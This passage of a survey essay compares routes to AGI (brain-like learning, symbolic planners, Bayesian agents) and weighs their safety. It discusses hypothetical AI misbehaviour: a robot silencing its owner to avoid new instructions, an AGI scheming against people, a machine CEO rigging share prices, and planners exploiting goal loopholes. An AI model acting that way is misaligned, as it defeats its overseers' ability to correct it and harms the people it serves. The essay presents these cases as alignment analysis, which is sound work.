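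Together they form a planner. The learning subsystem builds a world model and uses it to imagine possible plans, and the steering subsystem responds to their expected outcomes. Hawkins describes a similar exchange in his 2021 book on the Thousand Brains theory. The older parts of the brain signal hunger. The cortex recalls two places with food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The thought of tigers triggers alarm in the older parts, and the person drops the plan to cross the field.

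The judge does not understand the world. If it did, it would be a second intelligent system that needed motives of its own. Byrnes imagines a robot that has to prepare a colony on Mars. Its judge somehow gives a high score to the thought of a finished colony. When the robot imagines a plan in which an oxygen machine helps the colony, the judge records the pattern of activity for "oxygen machine" as good, without understanding what the pattern means. The same process spreads the high score to a gear for the machine and then to a lubricant for the gear. Without this process, the robot could not pursue any goal that takes many steps.

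A design that learns its world model but takes its goal from a programmer seemed the most plausible way to avoid the problems of learned goals. Byrnes's planner comes close to that design, but its world model consists of learned, unlabeled patterns. The programmer can write a rule about a number or a sensor reading, but nobody knows how to reliably connect a rule to the learned pattern for "a thriving colony".

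Byrnes sees two ways for the goal to go wrong, which match the outer and inner alignment problems that Hubinger and colleagues described. First, the programmers' rule may be a poor stand-in for what they want. Byrnes gives the example of a company whose lawyers insist that its machine chief executive value only a higher share price. The machine makes good decisions for a year or two while it works out how to break into the stock exchange and set the price to infinity. Second, the scores that the judge has recorded may drift away from the scores the rule would give the actual results. Byrnes points to Hawkins as an example, because Hawkins hopes in his book that human reason will overrule the older brain's drives, which in Byrnes's terms would be a learning subsystem acting against the judge that trained it.

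Language models learn much of their behaviour by imitating human writing. Byrnes argues that people learn from one another differently. If Bob says something that Alice does not understand, she asks what he means, whereas a language model trained on Bob's words learns to produce them in the same situation. A brain-like AGI would understand human values only as facts about people, with no built-in tendency to act on them. The reassurance Thorstad draws from language models would not apply to such a system, and Byrnes still believes that an AGI might follow an instruction literally, with terrible results.

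*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) concludes that, unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough, such an AGI will scheme against people and pursue its goals without caring whether they live or die. Byrnes sees nothing in the algorithm that would make it even slightly kind. For example, MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and plans with it, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero, and would not start looking after the ghosts in Pac-Man. He also cites capable people who have no sympathy for others as proof that intelligence can exist without kindness.

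The step from "kindness is not automatic" to "callousness is the default" is less secure. Most people have brains with this kind of architecture and are not callous, so some reward rules evidently produce a fair amount of concern for others. Byrnes has suggested making AGI safe by copying human social instincts, then reducing jealousy and increasing sympathy. But nobody can write the code for these instincts, which may be a jumble of responses that happened to help our ancestors on average. His own research aims at a breakthrough here, which would remove much of his reason for pessimism.

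Another researcher doubted that programmers would have to write the judge by hand, since they could train a neural network to recognise good plans. Byrnes agreed that this was possible but asked what the network would learn from, since nobody has a reliable set of examples of a machine accepting correction. A trained judge would also bring back the problems of learned goals. For example, a judge that had only seen red doors might approve of anything red.

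### Hawkins's map without motives

Hawkins shares most of Byrnes's picture of the cortex but rejects the danger. He argues that intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world, and that such a model, like a map, can be used for good or harm but has no wishes of its own. Greed and the urge to dominate come from older parts of the brain, so a copied cortex without those parts would have no such motives unless designers added them. He thinks a catastrophe would require a machine to accept its first instruction and ignore all later ones, and also to control enough of the world's resources to stop people from intervening, both of which he considers unlikely. He also expects designers to add safety features, as they do with cars that brake before a collision.

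Byrnes agrees that a model of the world contains no goals, but he argues that people will add some because they want machines that get things done. Hawkins makes the same point when he writes that nobody would want a team of construction robots on Mars to lie about in the sun all day. Clay and colleagues want their system to plan long-term actions and change the world to reach goals, so the Thousand Brains Project intends to build more than a model of the world without goals.

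Byrnes argues that a machine with a goal does not need to be told to resist new instructions. Suppose a robot wants only to fetch coffee and sees its owner coming to ask for tea. Its judge still scores plans by whether the coffee arrives, so a plan to switch off the microphone before the owner speaks scores well. Designers could add a goal of obeying later instructions, but getting any complex goal into the system accurately is an unsolved problem. Byrnes thinks simple safety devices are worth having but doubts that they would keep working, since a module that blocks the robot from copying its own code, for example, would be much less intelligent than the robot.

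Byrnes also doubts Hawkins's view that the cortex is noble and the older parts of the brain are brutish. In rodents, researchers have found groups of cells in the hypothalamus, one of the older parts, that are involved in both aggression and caring for young. Removing the older drives would remove the source of kindness as well as greed.

The idea of an AGI with no reward at all is harder to dismiss, and Byrnes found it attractive for a month or two. He gave it up mainly because he came to think reward guides thinking as well as action. Someone solving a hard problem has to decide which idea to pursue and when to abandon it, and people get good at mathematics partly by wanting to think about it. Monty is some evidence for Hawkins's view, since it chooses informative movements by a fixed rule, without reward. But it only chooses where to point a sensor next, which is much simpler than choosing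 a line of research.

### How fast and how cheaply

Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming graphics card, or something like it, could run a human-level AGI of this kind at human speed and even train it from scratch. He thinks the training would take a thousandth of the computation developers used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would make Byrnes's figure about 2 × 10²². Another reader of *Foom & Doom 1* estimated the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, 15 times Byrnes's figure. That much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025.

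In practice, Byrnes expects researchers to use around ten H100s, a data-centre chip, and to finish a training run in a couple of weeks. An H100 can perform very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten of them would need about 23 days for 2 × 10²² operations. These estimates are consistent with each other, but they all depend on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes. Some readers doubted that operations were the right measure, because the brain's strength may lie in how quickly signals travel across its many connections.

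Byrnes also guesses that once the new method first does something impressive enough to be clearly on the way to AGI, reaching superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about language models, assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. Byrnes guesses that the gap would last two years at most, and perhaps almost no time if a single training run crossed it.

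His main reason is his belief that intelligence has a simple core, and he adds two supporting points. First, a language model becomes useful early because it starts with a store of human knowledge that it can imitate. A system that has to work everything out for itself would look unimpressive until it had nearly all the necessary parts, just as AlphaZero had to reach the level of a skilled player before passing it. Second, once people understood the brain in outline, they could use about 100,000 neuroscience papers to fill in the details.

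The most developed objection to *Foom & Doom 1* is that capability usually arrives gradually. A reader argued that people would first run a weaker, less efficient version of the new method on huge clusters of chips. That version might need a thousand times more computation than the brain and still be better than people at some tasks. The reader expected that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a large cluster to train a system that could automate much of AI research. Developers might also combine the early versions with language models, which would make progress smoother.

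The reader also used AlphaZero to argue against Byrnes. Judging by how its playing strength rose with computation, going from a skilled human level at Go to far beyond the best human would probably take 30 to 300 times more computation. That gap is small compared with the growth of AI over the past decade, but not negligible.

A second reader argued that natural selection improves brains in small steps, each useful to the animal, so the brain's method probably combines many separate innovations, perhaps 20, that each help without the others. Engineers who had found only some of them would have a slower or less capable AGI and would have to work to find the rest. A third reader replied that the order of discovery could still matter. Steam engines improved step by step, but someone who copied a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place.

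Byrnes answered that each component might well be useful to an animal on its own, but that a system with only some of them would do nothing that language models could not already do. Such a system would not count as impressive, and his estimate starts only when a system does. He also doubts that engineers could speed up the early stages by adding imitation, since a device that made Alice repeat Bob's words would hinder her understanding.

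This makes the estimate hard to test, because any slow early progress would come before the period it covers. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs with huge commercial value are rare, and offers only a handful of precedents, such as wheels on suitcases. The human brain shows that this kind of intelligence is possible, but it is much weaker evidence about how quickly engineers would complete the final steps. Still, the two sides disagree about something observable. If early brain-like systems do useful work for years while remaining worse than people, Byrnes is wrong about speed, though he could still be right about the systems' motives.

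### Whether safety work can wait

Dileep George co-founded Numenta with Hawkins in 2005 and later joined Google DeepMind. He agrees with Byrnes that the cortex's algorithm may be the key to AGI, and he expects another approach to overtake language models as aeroplanes overtook airships. But he thinks safety work can largely follow the technology's development. If AI develops gradually, he expects people to notice the problems it causes and adapt, and he hopes they can keep strong AI as a tool rather than a successor.

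Byrnes replies that people often fail to solve obvious and severe problems. For example, the world remains vulnerable to a deadly engineered pandemic. The Soviet Union ratified a treaty against biological weapons in the 1970s but secretly continued a huge programme to make them. AGI could be an even harder problem, because its owners would profit immediately while everyone shared the risk, and because a persuasive AGI could recruit allies and set groups against each other.

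George's plan also looks much better if capability arrives gradually, because weak brain-like systems would then misbehave while people could still correct them. If Byrnes's estimate of two years is closer to the truth, there might be no such period. Byrnes also doubts that laws aimed at large data centres would catch a project this small.

Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work out how to give an AGI acceptable motives before they work out how it learns. In his account, human motives come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, so George could fully work out the cortex's algorithm and still not know what to put in the judge.

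## Symbolic systems: search, rules and program induction

A programmer would struggle to attach a goal to the concepts in Byrnes's design, because the machine learns them as unlabelled patterns. In symbolic systems, people choose the basic symbols and decide what each one stands for, so a programmer can write a goal directly in terms of blocks, people or chess pieces. But someone has to supply the symbols and the rules that connect them, which has proved very difficult outside narrow fields.

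### Facts, actions and a goal

A symbolic planner needs a list of facts, a list of possible actions and a goal. Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Is Not Right*, used one to control a simulated robot arm. Their test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a tower from one platform to another, one piece at a time, without ever putting a larger piece on a smaller one. For three blocks numbered by size, the starting facts could be:

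on(1, 2), on(2, 3), on(3, left), clear(1), clear(middle), clear(right)

The only action is to move block x from one place to another. Its preconditions, which must be true before the planner can use it, are that nothing is on top of x and that the destination is either an empty platform or a larger block with nothing on it. Its effects change the list of facts so that x is on the destination and its old place is clear. The goal is on(3, right), on(2, 3) and on(1, 2).

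This description doesn't include a solution, so the planner searches for one. It starts with the two legal opening moves, works out which facts would be true after each, and continues from there until it reaches a state where the goal is true. Three blocks allow 27 arrangements, and the shortest solution takes 7 moves. A puzzle with n blocks allows 3ⁿ arrangements and takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a tower of 64 blocks has about 3.4 × 10³⁰ arrangements. Practical planners therefore estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore those that seem closest first.

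The search routine works on any problem that someone can describe in this form, but the knowledge it uses is specific to each domain. For example, a planner that can stack blocks can't plan deliveries until someone describes roads and parcels.

### Deep Blue

In chess an opponent also chooses moves, so a plan has to work against the best replies. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997 without a neural network. It searched through possible moves and replies, scored the resulting positions, and chose its moves on the assumption that each side would play its best move.

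Alpha-beta search let Deep Blue skip most of the work. Suppose Deep Blue has found that move A leads to a score of at least 3 whatever the opponent does. It then considers move B, and the first reply it examines leads to a score of 1. It can drop B without examining the other replies, because the opponent can already hold it to 1 or less.

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and typically looked six to eight moves ahead, and much further in some lines. Its scoring formula had about 8,000 parts, and the builders set many of their values by analysing thousands of master games. Grandmasters also adjusted the program's rules. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), three of the builders, credit its success to the chess chip, the parallel hardware, the emphasis on extending the search, the scoring formula and the database of grandmaster games.

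A one-point margin over six games is small, but in 2006 another program, Deep Fritz, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik by 4 to 2 on an ordinary dual-core processor, examining only 8 million positions a second. A machine without a neural network can therefore pursue a written goal better than any human.

These programs were not general. Deep Blue, for example, could not have played draughts. Chess suits search unusually well because its rules specify every legal move and exactly what it does. Nobody has a comparable list of actions and their effects for running a company or negotiating a treaty.

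### Cyc and Hyperon

Douglas Lenat, who built Eurisko, tried to supply the missing knowledge by hand. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense as logical statements, such as that people die only once and that a container of water is heavier when full. The system could then draw conclusions that nobody had entered.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 it had about 24.5 million statements, nearly a hundred times the estimate, and had taken more than 1,000 person-years. It found some commercial uses but never became a general intelligence.

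In an often-told story, Cyc had been given the facts that people have no electrical parts and that a man called Fred was shaving with an electric razor. It inferred that "Fred while shaving" had electrical parts, and returned a question about whether he was still a person. A programmer could fix this with another rule, but every rule has exceptions, and people rarely notice that they know the exceptions until a machine gets one wrong. Many statements are also true only in some contexts. For example, vampires exist in *Dracula* but not in a hospital's records. Adding more statements also makes it harder to find the few that are relevant to a question.

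OpenCog Hyperon, a project led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, aims to build a system that acquires most of this knowledge itself. The central part of the system is a large network of linked symbols that holds facts, goals and programs. Several methods work on this network at once, including logical reasoning with uncertain facts, evolutionary program search and neural networks. Goertzel hopes each method will help when another gets stuck. For example, if logical reasoning has too many possible next steps, a neural network could suggest a few.

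Hyperon's programs are part of the store, so the system can inspect and rewrite them. This makes self-improvement easier but brings back a problem Lenat had with Eurisko, whose rules could change the code meant to restrain them. The argument for Hyperon's general ability is still based more on its design than on results. Hyperon might also count as a hybrid system, depending on how much its neural networks end up doing.

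### How AlexNot finds programs

Program induction searches for short programs that explain examples, instead of relying on hand-written knowledge. AlexNot, a recent system, does this without a neural network. Case and Danger tested it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen.

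In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each puzzle shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids, with a "before" and an "after" in each pair. The solver must find the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule, so a programmer can't write the rules in advance, and each puzzle has too few examples for ordinary deep learning. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting, and whether things are the same or different. People typically take 2.3 minutes per attempt.

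AlexNot scores a candidate program by how well it compresses the examples. As a simplified example, suppose a puzzle has three pairs of 10-by-10 grids in ten colours, and the hidden rule is to mirror the picture. Listing all 300 output cells takes about 3.3 bits per cell, or roughly 1,000 bits. A 5-bit program that copies the input unchanged might get 60 cells wrong. Correcting each one takes about 11.5 bits to give its position and colour, which brings the total to about 700 bits. A 10-bit program that mirrors the input needs no corrections, so its total is 10 bits. Because the score penalises both errors and complexity, a program that memorises the examples scores worse than one that captures the rule.

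AlexNot uses evolutionary search, changing its candidate programs and favouring those that compress better. This alone could take far too long. If there were 100 basic operations and a computer could test a million programs a second, trying every program of five operations would take nearly three hours, and every program of ten would take about three million years. AlexNot therefore has built-in pattern matchers that suggest promising operations. A matcher might detect that every output is symmetrical and suggest mirroring. If such suggestions left only five plausible operations at each step, the computer could test every program of ten in about ten seconds.

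AlexNot outputs a range of candidate answers weighted by plausibility, and a person can read the programs that generate them. A second version, AlexNot-ODE, searches for equations instead of grid rules and rediscovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy data.

### How its scores compare

AlexNot scored 13.33 per cent on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, equivalent to 16 of 120 tasks. It used 30 seconds of processor time per task, which cost about $0.000035.

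Case and Danger describe this as on a par with the top three entries in the 2025 ARC Prize contest, which is generous. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives those entries 24.03, 16.53 and 12.64 per cent, so AlexNot would have come third. The contest also used a private test set, whereas anyone can study the public one. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, the organisers matched the sets in difficulty so that a score on one would predict a score on another. But matching difficulty can't correct for developers adjusting a program after seeing the public tasks.

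The combined result is better evidence. Case and Danger joined AlexNot to NVARC, the deep-learning system that won in 2025, and the combined system scored 31.53 per cent on the leaderboard of Kaggle, the website that hosts the contest. If NVARC's earlier score is a fair baseline, AlexNot added about 7.5 percentage points by solving hidden tasks that NVARC had missed.

Large language models do far better. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July 2026 newsletter essay by Alberto, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

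| System | Method | ARC-AGI-2 score | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Symbolic program search | 13.33% | Public |
| NVARC | Deep network | 24.03% | Private |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Hybrid | 31.53% | Hidden tasks on Kaggle |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Large language model | Over 90% | Semi-private |

AlexNot's low cost is impressive, but small neural networks are cheap too. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million weights, tiny by current standards, trained only on ARC puzzles. It scored about 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and a group of eight such models scored about 22 per cent.

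AlexNot shows that a purely symbolic program can solve some unfamiliar problems, though it gives little reason to expect that more computing power alone would bring it to 90 per cent. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. AlexNot explains grids and takes no action in the world, so it is not an agent, but they have sketched how to extend it to ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games with unstated rules. A system that learns how a world responds to its actions, and then plans in it, has much of what the general argument for risk requires.

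### Hybrid robots

Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University compared two ways of solving the Hanoi puzzle with a simulated robot arm. One used π0, a vision-language-action model, which is a deep network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They trained it further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete solutions. The other was a hybrid in which a neural network located the blocks, a symbolic planner chose the moves and small networks carried them out. It learned its planning rules and movement skills from only 50 demonstrations of stacking blocks, with steps labelled by people, and its training included no complete solutions.

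The hybrid solved the three-block puzzle in 95 per cent of attempts, against 34 per cent for the better of two versions of π0. Neither approach had seen a complete four-block puzzle, but the hybrid solved it in 78 per cent of attempts, while both versions of π0 failed. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* reports that the hybrid took 34 minutes to train, compared with more than a day and a half for π0, and used 1 per cent of the energy.

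These results do not show that the planner accounts for the whole difference. One version of π0 received correct plans and still failed with four blocks, so at least part of its difficulty was in carrying them out. Small errors compound over successive moves. If every move were equally reliable, a 34 per cent success rate over seven moves would mean about 86 per cent per move, and only 10 per cent over the 15 moves that four blocks require. The hybrid's 95 per cent implies more than 99 per cent per move. The puzzle also suits a planner well, because a few lines of logic describe it completely.

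*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent for simulated household tasks, which are less orderly than the Hanoi puzzle. A neural network extracts the facts relevant to a task from images, and a symbolic search finds the steps. The agent completed 94.5 to 99.5 per cent of tasks in one simulator and 90.3 to 97.8 per cent in another. A small network with explicit rules about what each action does was more reliable than a much larger network that did both jobs. But the rules covered only the actions the simulator allowed.

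### Gary Marcus and his critics

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks should recognise patterns while classical methods handle planning and reasoning. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he cites the Tufts result as support. He connects it to a 2025 Apple paper in which language models solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with few discs but failed with more. A person who understands the puzzle can solve the larger versions too, and so can a short conventional program. Marcus also concedes that the Tufts system is "purpose-built" and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each situation requires.

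His critics mainly reply with the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's term. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* summarises it as the claim that methods that improve with more computation always beat handmade ones in the end. Transformer adds that scaling up language models still works well and that there is little hard evidence this will soon change. GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-2 fits this view, since nobody had to write rules about grids for the model.

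The bitter lesson counts heavily against Cyc, whose growth depended on people entering knowledge by hand. It counts much less against program search, which improves with more computation. Deep Blue won largely because it could examine a huge number of positions, although its builders also gave it a great deal of chess knowledge.

Marcus also argues, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, that the leading products have quietly become hybrids. He cites leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which one central file has 3,167 lines and is largely a set of if-then rules with 486 branch points. This shows that conventional code matters to the product, but not that the product's general ability comes from it. The language model could still write programs without that file, whereas the file could not write any on its own. Claude Code is therefore closer to a deep-learning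 system with tools than to a hybrid in which symbolic parts do a substantial share of the thinking.

GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and 99 per cent with software adapted to the model. ARC Prize found that it kept compact symbolic notes on each game, recording the positions and lengths of mechanisms and what each control did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls this extraordinarily vindicating, but warns that nobody knows how robust the ability is and that outsiders know little about how the system works.

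The notes support his claim that symbols help with planning. But if a deep network can write and use such notes unaided, there is less reason to build separate symbolic machinery. The notes don't make Astra a symbolic system, because its learned weights determine what it writes down and how it uses the notes.

### Whether a readable system is a safe one

Symbolic AI might be worth building for safety even if it were less capable. Case and Danger stress that a person can read and verify all of AlexNot's reasoning. Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, want to extend such benefits to neural networks by extracting rules from a network during training, reasoning about them formally and putting them back. They also describe a method for translating logical formulas into a simple network, with a proof that the network's lowest-energy states are exactly those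 that make the formulas true. Engineers could attach such a module to a larger network to impose safety rules.

A planner's rules can let us prove that it will never do certain things, which no amount of testing could establish for π0. At the start of the Hanoi puzzle, no block sits on a smaller one, and the only action moves a block onto an empty platform or a larger block. So no plan, whatever its length or goal, will put a block on a smaller one.

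Engineers can also read a proposed plan before the machine carries it out. Suppose a household robot's goal is that no dirty dish remains in the kitchen. It might plan to carry the dishes into the garden, which meets the goal as written. Someone who read the plan would notice and stop it. But whoever wrote the goal could read it too, and still missed the loophole. Requiring every dish in the house to be clean would leave another loophole, since a smashed plate is no longer a dish. A more capable planner might find a loophole through a plan too long or too technical for a person to judge.

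Symbolic systems can also be too large for people to inspect fully. Someone who spent ten seconds on each of Cyc's 24.5 million statements would need about 34 working years to read them all. Even then, they would not know what the statements imply together, because there are about 300 trillion pairs. Marcus himself calls the symbolic part of Claude Code "a mess", and Lenat could not see at first why one of Eurisko's readable rules scored so highly. Deep Blue's builders could read its code, but a full record of a three-minute search would list 36 billion positions. In the first game of the 1997 match, a bug made Deep Blue choose a legal move at random, and Kasparov took the move for a sign of superior intelligence. The builders could trace the error, which is an advantage over a neural network, but only after the move had been played.

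There are also limits to what anyone can prove about programs. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Engineers can still prove a great deal about programs they design to be verified, but they may not be able to do the same for a program found by search.

A proof about a plan also covers only the world its facts describe. Many symbolic systems treat any statement missing from their list of facts as false. If nobody has given the Hanoi planner a symbol for a hand, it will treat a platform as clear even when someone's hand is resting on it. In a hybrid system, a neural network may supply the facts, and one wrong fact can lead a correct planner to a harmful action. Tran and colleagues' proof has a similar limit, because it guarantees that the network represents the formulas but not that the formulas describe what people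 want.

Guarantees about a planner's behavior are strongest when its list of actions is short. If a planner can only move blocks, engineers can be sure its plans will never include breaking into a computer. An AGI would need much broader actions, such as sending a message, spending money or running a program. Once "run this program" is on the list, the planner can do anything a program can do on that machine, so a proof that it uses only permitted actions no longer rules out much.

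## Probabilistic systems: Bayesian models and planning under uncertainty

The Hanoi planner treats every statement as true or false, so it cannot represent uncertainty. A probabilistic system assigns each possibility a probability and updates it as evidence arrives. It can then account for uncertainty when it plans, for example by checking for a hand before it moves a block. Some researchers also want to use uncertainty as a safeguard, because a machine that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to let them stop it.

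### Bayesian inference

The rule for revising a probability is Bayes' theorem, in which the upright bar means "given":

P(cause | evidence) = P(evidence | cause) × P(cause) / P(evidence)

Suppose a boiler's pressure is too high on 10 days out of 100. A warning light comes on for 90 per cent of those days (9 days), but it also comes on by mistake for 20 per cent of the 90 normal days (18 days). So when the light is on, the probability that the pressure is too high is 9/27, or one third.

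The 10 per cent is the prior, and the one third is the posterior. If a second light with the same error rates but independent errors also comes on, the one third becomes the new prior and the probability rises to 69 per cent. A prior of zero would stay at zero however many lights came on, because Bayes' theorem multiplies by the prior.

### Programs that generate possible worlds

A probabilistic program describes how data come about and makes some of its choices at random. A program for the boiler would first choose high pressure with a probability of 10 per cent, and then turn the light on with a probability of 90 or 20 per cent, depending on the pressure. Each run simulates one possible day.

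The computer can also work backwards from the light to the pressure. It runs the program 1,000 times and throws away the runs in which the light stayed off. On average 270 runs remain, and the pressure is high in 90 of them, which again gives one third. The programmer only has to describe how causes produce effects, and a general routine works out the causes.

Such programs can contain loops and any number of objects. A program for street scenes might set the number of cars, place them and draw the picture. Running it backwards would turn a photograph into a list of cars and their positions. The unknown cause can even be another program, which makes the method a probabilistic form of program induction.

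Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum used this form in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015) to learn handwritten characters from a single example each. Their dataset had 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. The system represented each character as a drawing program that sets the number of strokes, builds each stroke from simple pen movements, decides where the strokes join and adds variation like that in human handwriting. It learned from 30 of the alphabets which movements are common and how much handwriting varies.

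In the main test, the system saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character, drawn by someone else, among 20 from its alphabet. Its error rate was 3.3 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for people, 13.5 per cent for a standard deep network and 8 per cent for a deep network designed for such comparisons. The system could also draw new versions of a character. Judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

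The researchers had built into the system the knowledge that characters consist of strokes, whereas the networks had to work with pixels. Deep networks trained on more characters later matched the system's accuracy at recognising them. The result is good evidence that a suitable description of how data arise can replace a great deal of training. But a person has to supply that description, and nobody has a comparably good one for law or politics.

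### Monte Carlo AIXI

An agent for unfamiliar environments would have to learn how each one works. AIXI, an idealized agent that weighs every computable explanation of its experience, does this in theory. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes a much weaker version that runs on a workstation.

They replaced "every program" with a family of prediction trees. Each tree uses up to the 96 most recent bits of the agent's history to give a probability for the next bit. The agent averages the predictions of all the trees, giving more weight to simple trees and to those that have predicted well so far.

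A separate routine plans by simulating possible futures. In the paper's version of Pac-Man, the agent has 4 actions and can receive any of 65,536 observations after each. There are about 5 × 10²¹ possible futures four moves ahead, even without counting different rewards. The planner samples 500 of them, concentrating on the moves that look best.

The agent started each of nine test tasks without knowing the rules. One task hides a tiger behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. Opening the gold door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door costs 100. Listening costs 1 point and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time. After listening once, opening the door that seems safe earns an average of

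0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5.

If the agent listens twice and hears the tiger behind the same door each time, it has a 97 per cent chance of being right, and the expected reward for opening the other door is about 6.7. A good agent therefore gives up some reward to gather information before it acts.

In a harder version, the agent could hear the tiger only while sitting in a chair but had to stand up to open a door. Veness and colleagues report that their agent averaged 3.97 points per move. With the same learned model and a simpler planner, the average fell to −0.97, so the difference came from planning.

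Given enough experience and search, the agent came close to the best possible play on the eight smaller tasks. It needed 5 million rounds of interaction to do so in a three-card form of poker, and more than ten seconds of search per move in the tiger task. The ninth task, the Pac-Man game, has about 10⁶⁰ states, and the agent could sense only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

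The results show that a Bayesian learner combined with a planner can master several unrelated small tasks without a neural network. Veness and colleagues say it is unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound, because its trees would need too much experience.

### AXIOM

A more recent agent does work from images, though very simple ones. *AXIOM* (2025), a paper from the company VERSES, describes a system of the same name that plays small video games without neural networks or gradient descent. It uses active inference, an approach that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed as a theory of the brain. An active inference agent prefers plans that should lead to good outcomes and also reduce its uncertainty. AXIOM scores each plan as

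Σ γᵗ × (predicted reward + 0.1 × predicted information gain)

where t counts the steps ahead and γ, which is 0.99, makes later steps count slightly less.

The world model has four parts. The first groups pixels into objects, and the second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. The third holds a collection of simple movements, such as falling or bouncing. The fourth records what tends to happen, and with what reward, when certain types of object come close to each other.

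When nothing in the model explains a new event, AXIOM immediately adds a component for it. Every 500 frames, it looks for components to merge. For example, it may lose a point when a ball hits one spot at the bottom of the screen, and later lose another when a ball hits a different spot there. Merging the components for these two events lets it predict that it will lose a point wherever a ball hits the bottom edge.

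The researchers compared AXIOM with two deep-learning agents known for learning from little experience. BBF learns which actions pay off, while DreamerV3 learns a world model. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn each of ten games, and the table gives the average total reward over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
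| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |

AXIOM also needed far fewer parameters, between 0.3 and 1.6 million, against 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It did worse than both rivals in Cross and Drive, according to its developers' own figures, although they claim it did at least as well as both in every game. Its lead is large in Hunt, Gold, Fruits and Explode. In Impact and Bounce, its lead over DreamerV3 may be due to chance, because the results varied so much between runs.

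VERSES designed the games as well as the agent and reported the results itself. The games consist of single-coloured shapes that move smoothly and rarely interact, which is the structure built into AXIOM's world model. The researchers checked that the deep networks could learn some of the games eventually. With 100,000 steps, BBF roughly matched AXIOM's score in Hunt, but neither rival caught up in Gold. The researchers acknowledge that people engineered AXIOM's basic assumptions about objects, and they leave harder games such as Minecraft to future work. The results are therefore good evidence that the right assumptions speed up learning, but weak evidence that the method would work where nobody knows what those assumptions are.

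### Why large models need shortcuts

Exact Bayesian inference has to consider every combination of possible causes. With 30 causes, each present or absent, there are about a billion combinations. With 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the atoms in the observable universe. The trees in Monte Carlo AIXI have a special structure that lets a computer average over them exactly, but a rich model of the world lacks that structure.

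Designers therefore approximate the posterior. The simplest sampling method runs the model repeatedly and discards the runs that don't match the evidence. This works for a boiler, but a program that draws street scenes might never produce one particular photograph. Better sampling methods start from one explanation and change it a little at a time, favouring changes that fit the evidence better. Variational inference, the method AXIOM uses, replaces the true posterior with the closest match from a simpler family. AXIOM's simpler family treats the objects on the screen as independent, which simplifies the calculation but loses information about how they depend on one another.

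A neural network can speed this up further. The programmer runs the probabilistic program forwards to produce, say, a million street scenes along with the cars that generated them, and trains a network to infer the cars from the picture. Given a photograph, the network produces likely explanations almost instantly, and the program calculates how well each one fits. People can inspect how this hybrid system scores explanations, but not how the network produces them. If the network never produces the true explanation, the system can assign high probability to a false one.

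### From prediction to action

The boiler model has no goal, because nothing in it ranks one outcome above another. An engineer can use it to calculate how likely it is that the pressure is too high, or what would happen if someone opened the release valve.

Suppose that the light is on and an operator has three options. Opening the valve always brings the pressure back to normal. The light then takes a fresh reading with the same error rates as before. The model makes these predictions:

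| Action | Chance that the light is off | Chance that the pressure is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 57% | 67% |
| Open the valve | 80% | 100% |
| Disconnect the sensor | 100% | 67% |

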